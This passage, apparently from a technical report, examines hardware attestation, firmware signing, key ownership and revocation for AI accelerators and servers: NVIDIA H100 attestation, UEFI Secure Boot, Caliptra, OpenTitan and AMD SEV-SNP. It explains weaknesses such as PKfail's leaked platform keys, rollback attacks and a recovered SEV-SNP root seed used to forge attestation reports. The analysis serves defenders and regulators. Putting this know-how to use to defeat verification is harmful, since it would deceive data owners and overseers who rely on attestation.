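4. It checks the signature on each manifest, again using its own copy of the root certificate for that chain.
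5. It compares the records in the report with the values that the manifests allow.

NVIDIA's list of results also includes several finer checks. The nonce in the report must match the one sent to the GPU. The verifier also sends a nonce with each request to the revocation service, and the response must contain the same nonce so the host can't replay an old response that showed a certificate as still good.

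A manifest is a signed file of reference values for one release. NVIDIA calls it a Reference Integrity Manifest, or RIM. The driver and the VBIOS have separate manifests, and the verifier checks that they do not both supply a value for the same record.

The verifier chooses manifests by the versions stated in the report, so old firmware will match its own old manifest. A match shows that the GPU runs a genuine NVIDIA release, but not that the release is the latest. Unless NVIDIA has withdrawn the old release, the hospital needs its own rule for the oldest version it will accept.

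Here is a small example with invented record numbers and shortened, invented hashes:

| Record | Subject | Value in the report | Allowed values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | VBIOS program | 9b41…e7 | 9b41…e7 | Match |
| 37 | Firewall configuration | c20d…18 | 5fa6…03 or 71be…c9 | Mismatch |

The verifier would reject this GPU even if every other record matched. If the signature is valid, the GPU has correctly reported a firewall configuration that NVIDIA does not list. The hash doesn't show how the configuration differs, so the cause could be an attack, a fault or an error in the manifest. This makes the record number useful to investigators. The oldest format in NVIDIA's documentation includes a field for mismatched records, with their measured and expected values.

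The current format contains an overall pass or fail result and 31 entries, including the GPU's model and identifier, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled. A regulator whose rules prohibited debugging could check that entry directly.

The hospital doesn't have to run the verifier itself. NVIDIA recommends its own remote service as the main method and offers local verification for machines without an internet connection, though it warns that local revocation data may be out of date. Intel's Trust Authority service also checks NVIDIA GPUs, but it gets the manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA even when it uses a local verifier. Intel can catch a mistake in how NVIDIA's service compares the records, but it has no independent source for what the records should contain.

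### The READY setting

After a successful check, the hospital can set the GPU to READY. In CC-On mode, the driver blocks work until the GPU is set to READY. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs may run only after attestation succeeds, but NVIDIA (2025), in release notes for the same technology, describes a weaker rule under which either the attestation software or the user can set READY, the latter by hand.

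This is reasonable for the hospital, which would risk only its own data by skipping the check. It is much less useful to a regulator, because a GPU in the READY state may never have passed attestation. To confirm that a GPU has passed, the regulator would need the signed report or the verifier's signed result.

The release notes also list a known issue with CC-DevTools, a mode that turns the security protections off so that engineers can measure performance. A GPU in this mode is READY from the start and will accept work, even though it will fail attestation and its report will identify the mode. A customer who checked only whether the GPU was READY could send data to an unprotected chip. NVIDIA advises attesting the GPU before giving it any work. Its newer *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* for server clusters lists the mode and the ready state separately, which would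 catch this case. However, both are labels in the cluster's management software, and the GPU does not sign them.

### Which processor signs?

Much of this account rests on what Gu and colleagues could observe from outside the chip. They intercepted the driver's messages and extracted real certificates and reports, so the evidence for the five certificates and the 64 records is good, but they could not observe the processors inside the GPU. In their earlier paper, they speculated that the GSP verifies SEC2's firmware with a public key stored in the hardware, but they didn't know how SEC2 receives its firmware or updates. A developer who asked on NVIDIA's forum what SEC2 does, in *About CE and SEC2*, was told that SEC2 is an internal name and that the company does not document it further.

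NVIDIA's own material gives three different answers about which processor signs the report:

- The patents attribute the report to SEC2 and describe SEC2 as the only processor that can reach the device identity key.
- The 2023 talk, as Gu and colleagues interpret it, gives the job to the FSP.
- The engineer on the forum wrote that the GSP signs. One isolated section of its software handles the SPDM messages and another, the attestation partition, signs them.

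The forum answer is probably the best guide to the H100, because it addresses a question about that chip, whereas a patent is written to cover many possible designs. It also fits the certificates that the researchers extracted, in which the device identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's read-only start-up code. Still, it is a short forum reply, and NVIDIA has not published a specification that would confirm or contradict it.

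The hospital's verifier performs the same checks whether the FSP or SEC2 signed the report. Gu and colleagues argue that the choice of processor makes no difference to security, because customers have to trust both, and this is true for the hospital. The choice matters more to a laboratory that a government asks to test the chip. To judge how hard it would be to steal the attestation key, the laboratory has to know which processor holds it and which software runs beside it.

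### Blackwell and later chips

On Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, Gu and colleagues found driver code that can start the GSP through SEC2, using a process much like the one that uses the FSP. They take this as a sign that NVIDIA is moving early security tasks into SEC2. The Linux documentation describes the FSP's method as not involving SEC2, so both methods appear to exist. The change could explain part of the disagreement about which component signs the report, if some of NVIDIA's material anticipated a later design.

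The August 2025 release notes list confidential computing on Blackwell's B200 as generally available, with one GPU for each virtual machine and a newer minimum version of the local verifier. But the architecture check in NVIDIA's list of results still includes only Hopper and the older Ampere generation.

Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper describes a virtual machine with up to eight Blackwell GPUs connected by encrypted NVLink. Asad and Grunseid later benchmarked this arrangement. Hopper also has an eight-GPU mode, but it doesn't encrypt traffic between the GPUs. A hospital that rents eight GPUs has to check eight reports, and it may also want evidence about the switches that connect the GPUs. The newest version of NVIDIA's results has an optional entry that identifies each GPU's connections to those switches.

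Larger systems contain more devices that sign. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes several parts that attest separately in the switch system of the GB200 NVL, a Blackwell-generation product. Some keep their keys in an external root of trust, some in an internal one, and others in a TPM. A verifier for a whole rack would have to handle all of them.

Blackwell can also use two newer standards, TDISP and IDE, that let a GPU exchange encrypted data directly with the virtual machine's protected memory. An H100 has to use a shared buffer outside that memory. The direct method is faster, but the main processor and any PCIe switch on the route must support it. It presumably also makes a correct attestation result more important, because the virtual machine gives the GPU access to memory it couldn't reach with the older method. In May, Red Hat (2026) described confidential computing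 on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as still to come.

NVIDIA is more open about attestation on BlueField-3, a processor that takes over networking from a server's main processor. It isn't an AI chip, but it uses SPDM, and NVIDIA states that it follows DICE. According to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, one certificate contains a 384-bit hash of the hardware configuration and the first mutable firmware, and the next contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. That last certificate's key signs the measurements. The public documentation therefore shows what goes into the BlueField's identifiers, which remains uncertain for the H100.

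ConnectX-9, a newer NVIDIA network chip, follows a similar pattern. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the factory stores one certificate in write-protected memory, and the chip generates further certificates at each start-up. It keeps these only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power.

DICE lets parties other than the manufacturer certify a device, as the Open Compute Project's tenant example shows. However, for the external root-of-trust chips in its systems, NVIDIA supports only attestation certificates that lead back to its own root. A hospital or government therefore could not certify those chips under its own root.

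## Who decides which firmware keys a chip trusts, and how are keys added?

Under secure boot, a chip runs firmware only if someone signed it with a key that the chip already trusts. Whoever can add or replace those keys decides what firmware the chip will run. Only NVIDIA can do this on its GPUs, but the owner of an ordinary PC or server can usually replace the maker's keys. Caliptra and OpenTitan, two open designs for roots of trust, divide the authority between the maker and the owner.

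### Only NVIDIA approves firmware for its GPUs

An H100's operator can read, change and reload the driver's kernel module (the part that runs inside the operating system) because it is open source. Gu and colleagues found that the module's source code includes the First Mutable Code, the small firmware program that the FSP checks first, as a finished binary file. The operator can copy this file, but any edit would make the FSP's signature check fail, and only NVIDIA has the private key to sign a new version.

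The message that delivers this program to the FSP also includes a public key, so an operator might try signing altered firmware with their own key and sending the matching public key with it. Chips normally prevent this by keeping a hash of each approved key in fuses and rejecting any other key. NVIDIA hasn't published how the FSP makes this check or any procedure for enrolling an owner's key.

This arrangement protects the hospital from firmware that the operator wrote, but not from NVIDIA. NVIDIA also publishes the reference values, and it could sign a special version of the firmware for one customer or government, which every GPU of that model would accept.

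A regulator that wanted a compute meter in firmware would also need a manufacturer's cooperation. Petrie and Aarne point out that this manufacturer might not have to be the main chip designer, because several companies make the components on an accelerator board. In their proposed guarantee processor, different kinds of update could need approval from different parties, and an update could change the rules for approving later ones.

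### The key lists on a PC or server

UEFI Secure Boot uses two sets of keys to control two lists of start-up software:

| Store | Contents | Who usually holds the private keys | What its keys can authorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One public key | The computer's manufacturer | Changes to any of the four stores |
| Key exchange keys (KEK) | A few public keys | The manufacturer and Microsoft | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists |
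| Allowed list (db) | Certificates and program hashes | Microsoft, sometimes the manufacturer | Start-up programs, but no changes to the lists |
| Forbidden list (dbx) | Certificates and program hashes | Not applicable | Nothing, since the firmware refuses whatever matches |

People usually go through the levels in order. *BRLY-2024-005*, an advisory from the firmware security company Binarly, gives the commands. They use the platform key to sign an update that adds a new key exchange key, then use that new key to sign an update that adds a certificate to the allowed list. After that, the computer will start any program signed with the certificate's private key.

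These rules apply only once a computer has a platform key. Until then, it is in setup mode, and software can write to all four stores without a signature. Installing a platform key puts the computer in user mode, where the firmware rejects unsigned changes. To return to setup mode, someone has to delete the platform key, either with a command signed by that key or through the firmware's settings menu. Most owners have to use the menu because the manufacturer has the private key.

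An owner who wants full control can replace everything:

1. The owner generates three key pairs, for the platform key, the key exchange key and the allowed list, preferably on a computer that is never online.
2. They save copies of the existing lists in case something goes wrong.
3. They delete the platform key in the settings menu, which puts the machine in setup mode.
4. They write the allowed list first, then the key exchange key, and the platform key last, because installing it ends setup mode.
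5. They sign their bootloader with the private key for the allowed list and restart with secure boot on.

A common mistake in the fourth step is to leave out Microsoft's certificate for third-party software. Graphics and network cards often come with small start-up drivers signed under that certificate, and without it a card may not work until the operating system loads. The owner's new keys control only what the server's main processor runs, so the H100 in the same server still accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA.

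### How Linux users add a key

Most Linux users never change the four stores. They use shim, a small bootloader that Microsoft signs so that ordinary PCs will start it. Shim contains a Linux distribution's certificate and uses it to check the next program. It also accepts Machine Owner Keys (MOKs), which are kept in a separate list that the computer's owner controls.

NVIDIA's driver is a common reason to add one. If the owner compiles the kernel module on their own machine, the distribution hasn't signed it, and a Linux system that enforces secure boot will usually refuse to load it. The owner can fix this as follows:

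1. The owner creates a key pair and signs the module with the private key.
2. They run a program called mokutil, which asks for a one-time password and leaves a request to enrol the public key.
3. They restart the computer. Shim finds the request and opens a menu called MokManager before the operating system loads.
4. At the console, the owner inspects the key, confirms the request and types the password.
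5. MokManager adds the key to the list, and the computer restarts.

Malware that controlled the operating system could complete the first two steps, but it couldn't confirm the request in MokManager, which requires keypresses at the console. It also couldn't add the key to the list directly, because only start-up code can write to the firmware variable that stores the list. On many servers, however, administrators can reach the console over the network through a management controller, so confirmation may require only a second login rather than someone at the machine.

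### PKfail

In 2024, Binarly found that many manufacturers had mismanaged the platform key, the most powerful key in this system. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to PC makers, had provided a default platform key not meant for production machines. The name on the certificates for such keys typically began with "DO NOT TRUST". According to SecurityWeek, several major manufacturers never replaced the default key, and its private half had leaked.

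An attacker with that private key and administrator access to an affected computer could add a key exchange key, then a certificate, and then start malicious code with secure boot still on. Binarly confirmed these steps on a Gigabyte computer.

Binarly's *PKfail Untrusted Platform Keys Undermine Secure Boot on UEFI Ecosystem* identified 22 untrusted keys and almost 900 affected devices. More than 10% of the firmware images in the company's collection had one of these keys, as did 8% of the images from the previous four years. The earliest affected image dated from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024.

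Binarly also offered a free scanner, and by September 2024 people had uploaded 10,095 different firmware images to it. Binarly (2024) reported untrusted keys in 791 of them (7.8%), including images from enterprise servers, medical devices and voting machines. The company gives the rate as 8.5%, which is 791 divided by the 9,304 safe images rather than by the total. The people who uploaded images had some reason to check them, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for computers in general.

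PKfail affected somewhere near a thousand device models, though the counts differ slightly. Candid.Technology's *PKfail flaw affects 972 devices 791 firmware* reported that the number had risen from 513 to 972, although Binarly's first count was already close to 900. The outlet may have started from a narrower list.

According to slides by Binarly (2024), the company notified CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, on 17 April and published its findings on 24 July. CERT/CC advises owners to install updated firmware from their manufacturer. Microsoft and its partners have also released a tool that replaces the test keys. Both remedies work only if someone applies them to each machine.

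A platform key can be replaced, but Intel's Boot Guard, which checks a PC's firmware before UEFI starts, relies on a hash fused into the hardware. Binarly (2025) explains that after manufacturers' Boot Guard keys leaked, the affected machines were still vulnerable years later because nobody could change that hash.

Measured boot could have helped here, because a verifier that checks the hash of the allowed list, as Microsoft's does in Azure, would have detected the extra certificate even with secure boot on.

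### Caliptra asks for two signatures

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that manufacturers can build into processors, GPUs and other data-centre chips. The Open Compute Project dates the first full version of the Caliptra specification to March 2024 and version 2.0 to July 2025. The CHIPS Alliance, a group that develops open-source hardware, maintains the code.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* requires both the chip's vendor and its owner to sign the firmware that Caliptra runs. At a cold start, Caliptra compares the vendor's public keys in the firmware image with a hash in the chip's fuses. It also reads the owner's public key from the image and checks the owner's signature. Caliptra keeps the owner's key in memory until the next cold start, and any update installed before then also needs both signatures.

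The owner's key can stop a chip from running a vendor release that the owner hasn't approved, but it doesn't let the owner run firmware that the vendor hasn't signed. A researcher therefore couldn't load modified firmware with this key alone.

Because the owner's key arrives with the firmware, someone else could take a genuine vendor image, sign it with their own key and load it. The chip can prevent this by giving Caliptra the hash of the expected owner key, so that Caliptra rejects images signed with any other key. Without that hash, Caliptra will start the image, and the owner has to detect the substitution through attestation.

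An earlier version of CHIPS Alliance's *ROM spec* for Caliptra firmware lists the expected owner hash as a fuse, while a later version lists it as a register. The difference matters when a chip changes owners. A chip can load a new value into a register at every start, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* warns that nobody can overwrite a locked fuse partition for the life of the device, except to clear certain partitions when the device is retired.

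CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* argues that permanent owner keys tie refurbished hardware to its first owner, so companies either scrap working machines or weaken the security to reuse them. The Caliptra project is implementing a replacement for these keys, based on an Open Compute Project specification. NVIDIA engineers wrote that specification, but NVIDIA's own GPUs don't offer owners a similar feature.

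### Taking and giving up ownership

The Open Compute Project specification gives the owner two key pairs. The code key signs firmware, and the lock key controls who may change the code key. Ownership then works like this:

1. The owner installs the public half of the code key. The device now requires the owner's signature on firmware, but it loses the key when the power goes off.
2. To make the arrangement permanent, the owner installs the public half of the lock key and signs the request with the private half. Both public keys now survive a loss of power.
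3. To give up the device, the owner asks it for a challenge and signs that challenge with the lock key.
4. The device checks the signature, erases the lock key and moves the code key to temporary memory. The next power cycle erases the code key as well, and only the vendor's keys remain.

The first step needs no authorisation from the vendor or the previous owner, and the device accepts whoever takes it first. A large data centre therefore does not have to coordinate every sale with a manufacturer, but a thief could intercept a shipment and lock the devices with the thief's own keys. The specification relies on attestation to reveal this and on a recovery procedure to undo it.

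The vendor can recover a device by signing a challenge with its own key and clearing the owner's keys. This helps an owner who has lost the lock key, but it also lets the vendor remove an owner without their consent. The specification allows vendors to offer an opt-out, but a lost key could then leave the device permanently unusable.

The owner chooses the type of challenge when locking the device. A random nonce is the safest. A fixed value is easier to manage across thousands of machines, but one leaked signature could then unlock every device with the same lock key.

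An owner who doesn't want to sign firmware can install only the lock key. The device still uses the vendor's keys, and nobody can enrol a code key without the owner's permission.

The specification also outlines an arrangement that might suit the hospital, although its details are still under discussion. The hospital would hold the code key and the operator would hold the lock key. The operator couldn't start firmware that the hospital hadn't signed, but it could take the machine back at the end of the lease.

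The chip's device identity key survives all of these changes. Because that key can't be renewed, a thief who copied the fused secret behind it before delivery could impersonate the chip indefinitely. Caliptra therefore lets an owner burn fresh random data into fuses to create a second, local identity. The owner records this identity when the chip arrives and afterward accepts no other local identity for it. The chip has only two slots for this data, so the buyer of a used chip may find both full. In that case the chip still works, but the buyer can't add their own secret.

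### OpenTitan gives each owner a new identity

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip. The chip's maker signs the early start-up code and its owner signs everything that runs afterwards, so the owner can run software that the maker has never seen.

OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes how a chip changes hands:

1. The current owner wipes any secrets from the chip and sends a signed unlock command, which includes a nonce unique to that chip and period of ownership.
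2. The chip enters an unlocked state. Its attestation identifies it as unlocked and no longer names an owner.
3. The new owner creates three kinds of key: one for signing code, one for unlocking the chip later and one for approving the next owner.
4. The previous owner signs the new public keys. The maker can also do this, but it can't unlock a chip that still has an owner.
5. The maker's start-up code checks the signature, erases the previous owner's code and data, generates a new random secret for the new owner and stores their public keys.
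6. The chip restarts with the new owner's software. If that software's signature is valid, the chip disables the old keys and locks itself to the new owner.

The old keys remain until the last step because the new ones might be faulty, or someone might have tampered with them on the way. Without the old keys, a failed transfer could leave the chip with no usable owner.

OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes two identities for each chip. The Creator Identity is created at manufacture and certifies that the chip is genuine. The chip generates a new Owner Identity at each transfer of ownership, and the Creator Identity certifies it. A verifier can therefore recognise the same chip under a new owner, while the previous owner's identity no longer works.

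A newer draft by OpenTitan aims to let owners transfer chips without the maker's help or interference. The current owner can name the next owner in the unlock command or let anyone become the next owner. The current owner can also restrict the unlock key to changing their own settings, which limits the damage if the key leaks. The maker has to intervene only if the chip enters a recovery state with no owner.

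The draft is less clear about whether the previous owner's software is erased. It lists erasure as part of the transfer but marks an option to erase that storage as "currently unimplemented". A seller would be wise to wipe the chip before the transfer.

### Do any AI chips use these designs?

It is hard to find an AI accelerator, or a server built for one, whose public documentation names Caliptra or OpenTitan as its root of trust. Caliptra's specification includes GPUs among its intended uses, but this doesn't show that any GPU on sale contains it. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* lists a silicon root of trust and support for SPDM among the security features of AMD's Instinct MI455X GPU. That description would fit either a chip with Caliptra or one with a proprietary design that accepts only AMD's keys. Even a chip that contains Caliptra may not offer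 ownership transfer, because the manufacturer has to support that feature.

### What an owner's key has to change in the report

If an accelerator accepted owner keys and the operator enrolled one, the hospital would need to know, because the operator could then approve or block firmware. NVIDIA's current results show whether secure boot is on, but that would not be enough, because secure boot would still be on with the operator's key among its trusted keys.

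The Open Compute Project recommends that reports include the device's current ownership state, hashes of the code and lock keys, and the key that approved the running firmware. The state matters because if the owner hasn't locked the device, it will lose the owner's key at the next power cycle and could then accept someone else's. The running firmware's key needs a separate entry because the owner may have changed keys since the device started.

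The attestation key should change too. Caliptra includes the owner's key in the DICE calculation:

next secret = KDF(current secret, firmware measurement, security state, hash of owner keys)

If the operator replaced the hospital's owner key, the chip would therefore derive a new attestation key, as it does when its firmware changes. The certificate for the new key would still lead back to the factory and would show that the owner key was different. CHIPS Alliance specifies a hash of a list of owner keys, so an owner can switch between listed keys without changing the hash.

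Changing the keys that a PC's firmware or shim trusts changes the measurements in the TPM, but not the TPM's attestation key. The firmware records the platform key, the key exchange keys, and the lists of allowed and forbidden signatures, while shim records the Machine Owner Keys. A verifier that doesn't check shim's record could miss a key that the owner added through MokManager.

A key's hash doesn't show who owns the key. The manufacturer can publish reference values for its own keys, but it has no list of the keys its customers create. The hospital would have to get the operator's public key separately, check that it matched the hash, and decide whether to trust firmware the operator had approved.

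## How are compromised keys and old firmware withdrawn?

Suppose NVIDIA signs a firmware release in January and someone finds a serious flaw in it in June. The signature is still valid, because the check uses only the file, the signature and NVIDIA's public key, and none of these has changed. An operator who kept a copy could load the release years later, and secure boot would accept it. A leaked private key is worse, because the thief can sign new programs with it, and a signature alone doesn't show whether it was made before or after the theft.

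Manufacturers therefore need separate mechanisms for revocation. Forbidden lists, generation numbers and version counters make the device itself refuse the old software. Certificate status checks and withdrawn reference values affect only whether the verifier accepts the device, so the GPU keeps running but the hospital stops sending it records.

| Tool | What does the refusing | If the machine stays offline |
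|---|---|---|
| Forbidden list (dbx) | The computer's start-up firmware | It enforces the last list it received |
| Generation numbers (SBAT) | The shim bootloader | It enforces the last minimum it received |
| Version counter in fuses | The chip | It enforces the count it has already burned |
| Certificate status check | The verifier | The verifier gets no answer, or relies on a stored one |
| Withdrawn reference values | The verifier | A verifier with stored values still accepts the old release |

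An owner who wants to keep flawed firmware can avoid the tools on the device by never installing the update that delivers them. Skipping the update doesn't work against an up-to-date verifier, because the owner still needs its approval. The verifier's tools would therefore be more useful to a regulator facing a reluctant owner, as long as the owner loses something when a report fails.

### Forbidden lists and generation numbers

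UEFI Secure Boot's forbidden list, dbx, can block a single build of a program by its hash, or use a certificate to block everything signed with that certificate's key, including programs that have nothing wrong with them.

The list has to fit in a small area of firmware storage, often about 32 kilobytes. Each entry takes up 48 bytes, 32 for the hash and 16 to identify who added it, so the list can hold fewer than 700. In 2020, researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in the bootloader GRUB, which most Linux distributions use. Every distribution had its own builds of GRUB, and blocking them took about 150 hashes and three certificates, which used roughly a third of the space.

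Shim's developers responded with Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT). Each start-up program now includes a short table of its components, with a generation number for each. Developers raise the number only when they fix a security flaw that justifies withdrawing older versions. Shim stores a minimum for each component and refuses anything lower. If the minimum for GRUB is 3, shim rejects generation 1 and 2 builds from every distribution, so one line of text can replace 150 hashes.

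UEFI firmware doesn't read these numbers, so the protection depends on shim. An attacker could start a copy of shim from before SBAT existed, unless the forbidden list blocks that copy. Raising the minimum by mistake can also disable healthy machines. In August 2024, a Windows update raised the minimum on some computers that also had Linux installed. Microsoft had meant to skip these computers but failed to detect them, and Linux would not start on them. Many owners got it running again by switching secure boot off.

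### Version counters in fuses

AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines a security version number as a number that only increases and sets the minimum acceptable version. A chip can store this minimum by burning one fuse for each step. A burned fuse can't be restored, whereas resetting a computer's firmware may bring back an old forbidden list.

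For example, a chip with eight such fuses, three of them burned, will not run any release numbered below 3. Once release 4 has started successfully, the chip burns a fourth fuse and can never run release 3 again. The manufacturer can do this only eight times in the chip's life, so it will probably save the fuses for serious flaws and leave releases with minor flaws usable. It also has to be confident in release 4, because a customer who finds that it crashes cannot go back to an older release.

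An H100's report includes a measurement of its firmware revocation fuses, so a verifier with the right reference values could check which old releases the GPU can no longer run. NVIDIA's public documents don't make clear when the company burns these fuses.

### Certificate status and withdrawn reference values

None of these tools helps if someone steals a GPU's attestation key. The thief can sign false reports on a laptop, where no fuse or forbidden list applies, and only the verifier can reject them. The verifier can download a certificate revocation list, which contains every certificate the issuer has cancelled, or check certificates one at a time through an online service. NVIDIA's verifier uses an online service.

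Verifiers need a rule for revocation queries that get no answer. The hospital's queries travel through the operator's network, and the operator can block them. If the verifier accepts a certificate when no answer comes, the operator can easily hide a revocation by blocking the query. If it rejects the certificate instead, an outage at NVIDIA stops the hospital's work. Verifiers can compromise by storing answers for a few days, but a thief can then use the stolen key until the stored answer expires.

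When the keys are safe but a release is faulty, the manufacturer can withdraw the release's reference values by taking the manifest off its server or revoking the certificate used to sign it. A report from the faulty release then has no approved values to match. However, a verifier that keeps its own copy of the manifest won't detect the removal, and will detect the revocation only if it checks the certificate's status. The manufacturer may also act more slowly than a cautious customer would like.

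Under DICE, a device that loads new firmware derives a new attestation key, but the Open Compute Project points out that this only deactivates the old key's certificate. If the operator reloads the old firmware, the device derives the old key again and the certificate works as before. To cancel the certificate permanently, its issuer has to put it on a revocation list.

After a manufacturer ships a fix, a data centre can also use attestation to find the machines that still lack the fix. The Trusted Computing Group considers this especially valuable when the flaw could make a device misreport its own state. But in that case the flawed device itself signs the report, so the version number in the report can't be taken on trust.

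### Keys that depend on the firmware version

AMD addresses this problem in SEV-SNP, which creates confidential virtual machines, like the hospital's, on its EPYC server processors. A small security processor inside the chip signs the attestation reports.

Older versions of SEV signed every report with the same key for the life of the chip, and the firmware version was only a field in the report. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how an attacker could roll the chip back to firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and sign reports listing any firmware version. Updating the firmware didn't help, because the new firmware used the same key.

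With SEV-SNP, the key depends on the version. Each chip has a secret root seed in its fuses. Read-only start-up code hashes the seed repeatedly, passes the result to the firmware and blocks access to the seed. Newer firmware gets a value that has gone through fewer hashes:

K(v − 1) = H(K(v))

Here K(v) is the secret for version v and H is a hash function. Version numbers go up to 255, and K(255) is the root seed. The start-up code therefore needs 252 hashes to reach K(3), one more to reach K(2) and another to reach K(1).

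| Firmware running | Secrets it can compute | Secrets it cannot compute |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | K(1) | K(2), K(3) |
| Version 2 | K(1), K(2) | K(3) |
| Version 3 | K(1), K(2), K(3) | None of these three |

Suppose version 1 has a flaw that version 2 fixes. An attacker who takes control of version 1 learns K(1), but would have to reverse the hash to get K(2). The attacker can write "version 2" in a report, but can sign it only with the version 1 key, which AMD's certificate identifies as version 1. If the hospital's verifier requires at least version 2, it rejects the report.

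Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) write in *AMD SEV-SNP* that an attacker who knows the signing key for one version can't compute the key for any other. This is consistent with the table because their claim is about the finished signing key, which the chip derives from K(v) through further one-way steps. A leaked signing key therefore reveals nothing about K(v) or its neighbours.

A real chip is also more complicated than the example. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) lists four components with separate version numbers: the security processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the main processor's microcode (low-level code that controls how it carries out instructions). All four numbers affect the key.

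AMD lets new firmware compute old secrets so that operators can update gradually. Powell describes three versions that the chip tracks at once:

reported ≤ committed ≤ current

The current version is the one running. The committed version is the lowest that the operator can return to, and the reported version determines which key signs reports. An operator might run version 3 on trial with version 2 committed and version 1 reported. The operator can return to version 2 if version 3 crashes, or commit version 3 if it works, after which the operator can no longer go back to version 2. Meanwhile, customers who don't yet have certificates for the newer versions can still check reports signed with the version 1 key.

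Powell suggests that customers check the committed version to see whether the firmware fixes the flaws they care about. Asad and colleagues recommend setting a minimum for the reported version, which is safer because the signing key proves that version. Compromised version 1 firmware could sign a report that gave the committed version as 3, and a verifier that checked only that field would accept it. A strict verifier can require a minimum for both versions.

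The hospital also needs to know what minimum version to set. AMD's security bulletins list fixes alongside the version numbers that should appear in attestation reports (AMD, 2026). After an earlier flaw allowed malicious microcode to load, AMD told customers that a virtual machine could confirm the fix through its attestation report. The newest report format also has fields for the fixes that were active when the virtual machine started and when the chip signed the report, so the verifier can check for a fix directly instead of inferring it from a version number.

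### A recovered root seed

In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported that they had recovered the root seed from an EPYC Milan processor, from the first generation with SEV-SNP. Anyone with a chip's root seed can compute K(v) for every version and forge a report that gives whichever version the verifier requires. Raising the minimum version no longer helps on such a chip, and new firmware can't replace the seed, which is stored in fuses.

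Each chip has its own seed, so the finding doesn't expose every Milan processor at once. But one recovered seed is enough to fool a verifier that accepts any genuine Milan chip. The hospital could require a particular chip's identifier, but this would help only if the operator hadn't recovered that chip's seed.

Revoking a single affected chip also looks difficult because, according to AMD's certificate specification, every chip's certificate has the serial number zero. A standard revocation list identifies certificates by issuer and serial number, so AMD's list apparently can't single out one chip. AMD could revoke the intermediate certificate for the whole product line, but verifiers would then reject healthy chips too. A customer could instead keep a private list of affected chips' identifiers, but only if someone knew which chips were affected.

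Shen and Qin quote AMD's reply of 29 April 2026, which said that its internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depends on an earlier one that uses a flaw AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a bulletin about the earlier attack, says that AMD mitigated this legacy problem in 2021 and that the attack is impossible on firmware released since. The bulletin doesn't mention the recovery of the root seed.

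This answer is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers and keeps them updated. It is much weaker for the hospital, because SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from an operator who might deliberately reinstall old firmware. Shen and Qin note that Milan's start-up code has no rollback protection and is read-only, so the protection can't be added later. Milan relied on version-dependent keys to expose old firmware, but someone with the root seed can forge them. Their experiments cover only Milan, so they don't show that later generations have the same weakness.

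### The 2011 Secure Boot certificates expire

Certificates also have expiry dates, which allow an issuer to replace old keys on a schedule. The largest recent test came in 2026, when the certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011 for UEFI Secure Boot expired. PCs and servers from many manufacturers rely on them. Microsoft gave these dates:

| 2011 certificate | Expired in 2026 | What its key signs | Replacement |
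|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June | Other companies' start-up software, including shim | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023, plus a separate certificate for add-in cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October | The Windows bootloader | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

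Computers didn't stop working on those dates, because UEFI firmware generally ignores a certificate's expiry date when it checks a start-up program. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) reports that a machine without the new certificates starts and runs normally, but in a "degraded security state" in which it gets no new protections for the start-up process. For example, it can't accept additions to the forbidden list if Microsoft signs them with the new key.

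The expiry of a signing certificate doesn't withdraw anything by itself. A computer that still has the 2011 Windows certificate on its allowed list will start any bootloader signed under it, including the flawed old ones that BlackLotus exploited, unless the forbidden list blocks that bootloader. Microsoft lets administrators put the whole certificate on the forbidden list, but made this step optional because it also stops older installation and recovery media from starting.

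Microsoft said in *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) that it would deliver the replacement Secure Boot certificates through monthly Windows updates to machines that provided enough diagnostic data. Organisations that manage their own machines could install them on their own schedule, and some servers needed a different process. Linux users could generally get them through the update tool fwupd, according to OSnews' *The original Secure Boot certificates are about to expire* (2026).

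Some computers needed new firmware from their manufacturer first. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) warns that manufacturers may offer this only during a device's support period. Versions of Windows that no longer receive updates were left out unless the computer's owner had joined Microsoft's extended security programme.

Even a successful update could cause trouble later, because a computer stores its active key lists separately from the defaults in its firmware. Microsoft explains that Windows updates the active lists, while the manufacturer's firmware update changes the defaults. If someone resets secure boot on a machine with old defaults, the 2023 certificate disappears from the allowed list and a bootloader that depends on it won't start, according to Windows Report's *Windows Secure Boot Certificates Expire in 2026, Microsoft Warns of Update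 Risks*. *CVE-2026-21265 Secure Boot Certificate Expiration Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, a repost of Microsoft's security notice, adds that firmware defects could make the certificate update itself fail or behave unpredictably.

Microsoft added status badges to Windows to show whether a machine had the new certificates. Help Net Security's *Windows Security app gets Secure Boot certificate status indicators* (2026) reports that the badges were off by default on servers and on PCs that organisations manage. Where they were on, a user could dismiss a yellow warning, and an administrator could accept the risk behind a red one. Either action turned the badge green, although the certificates had not changed.

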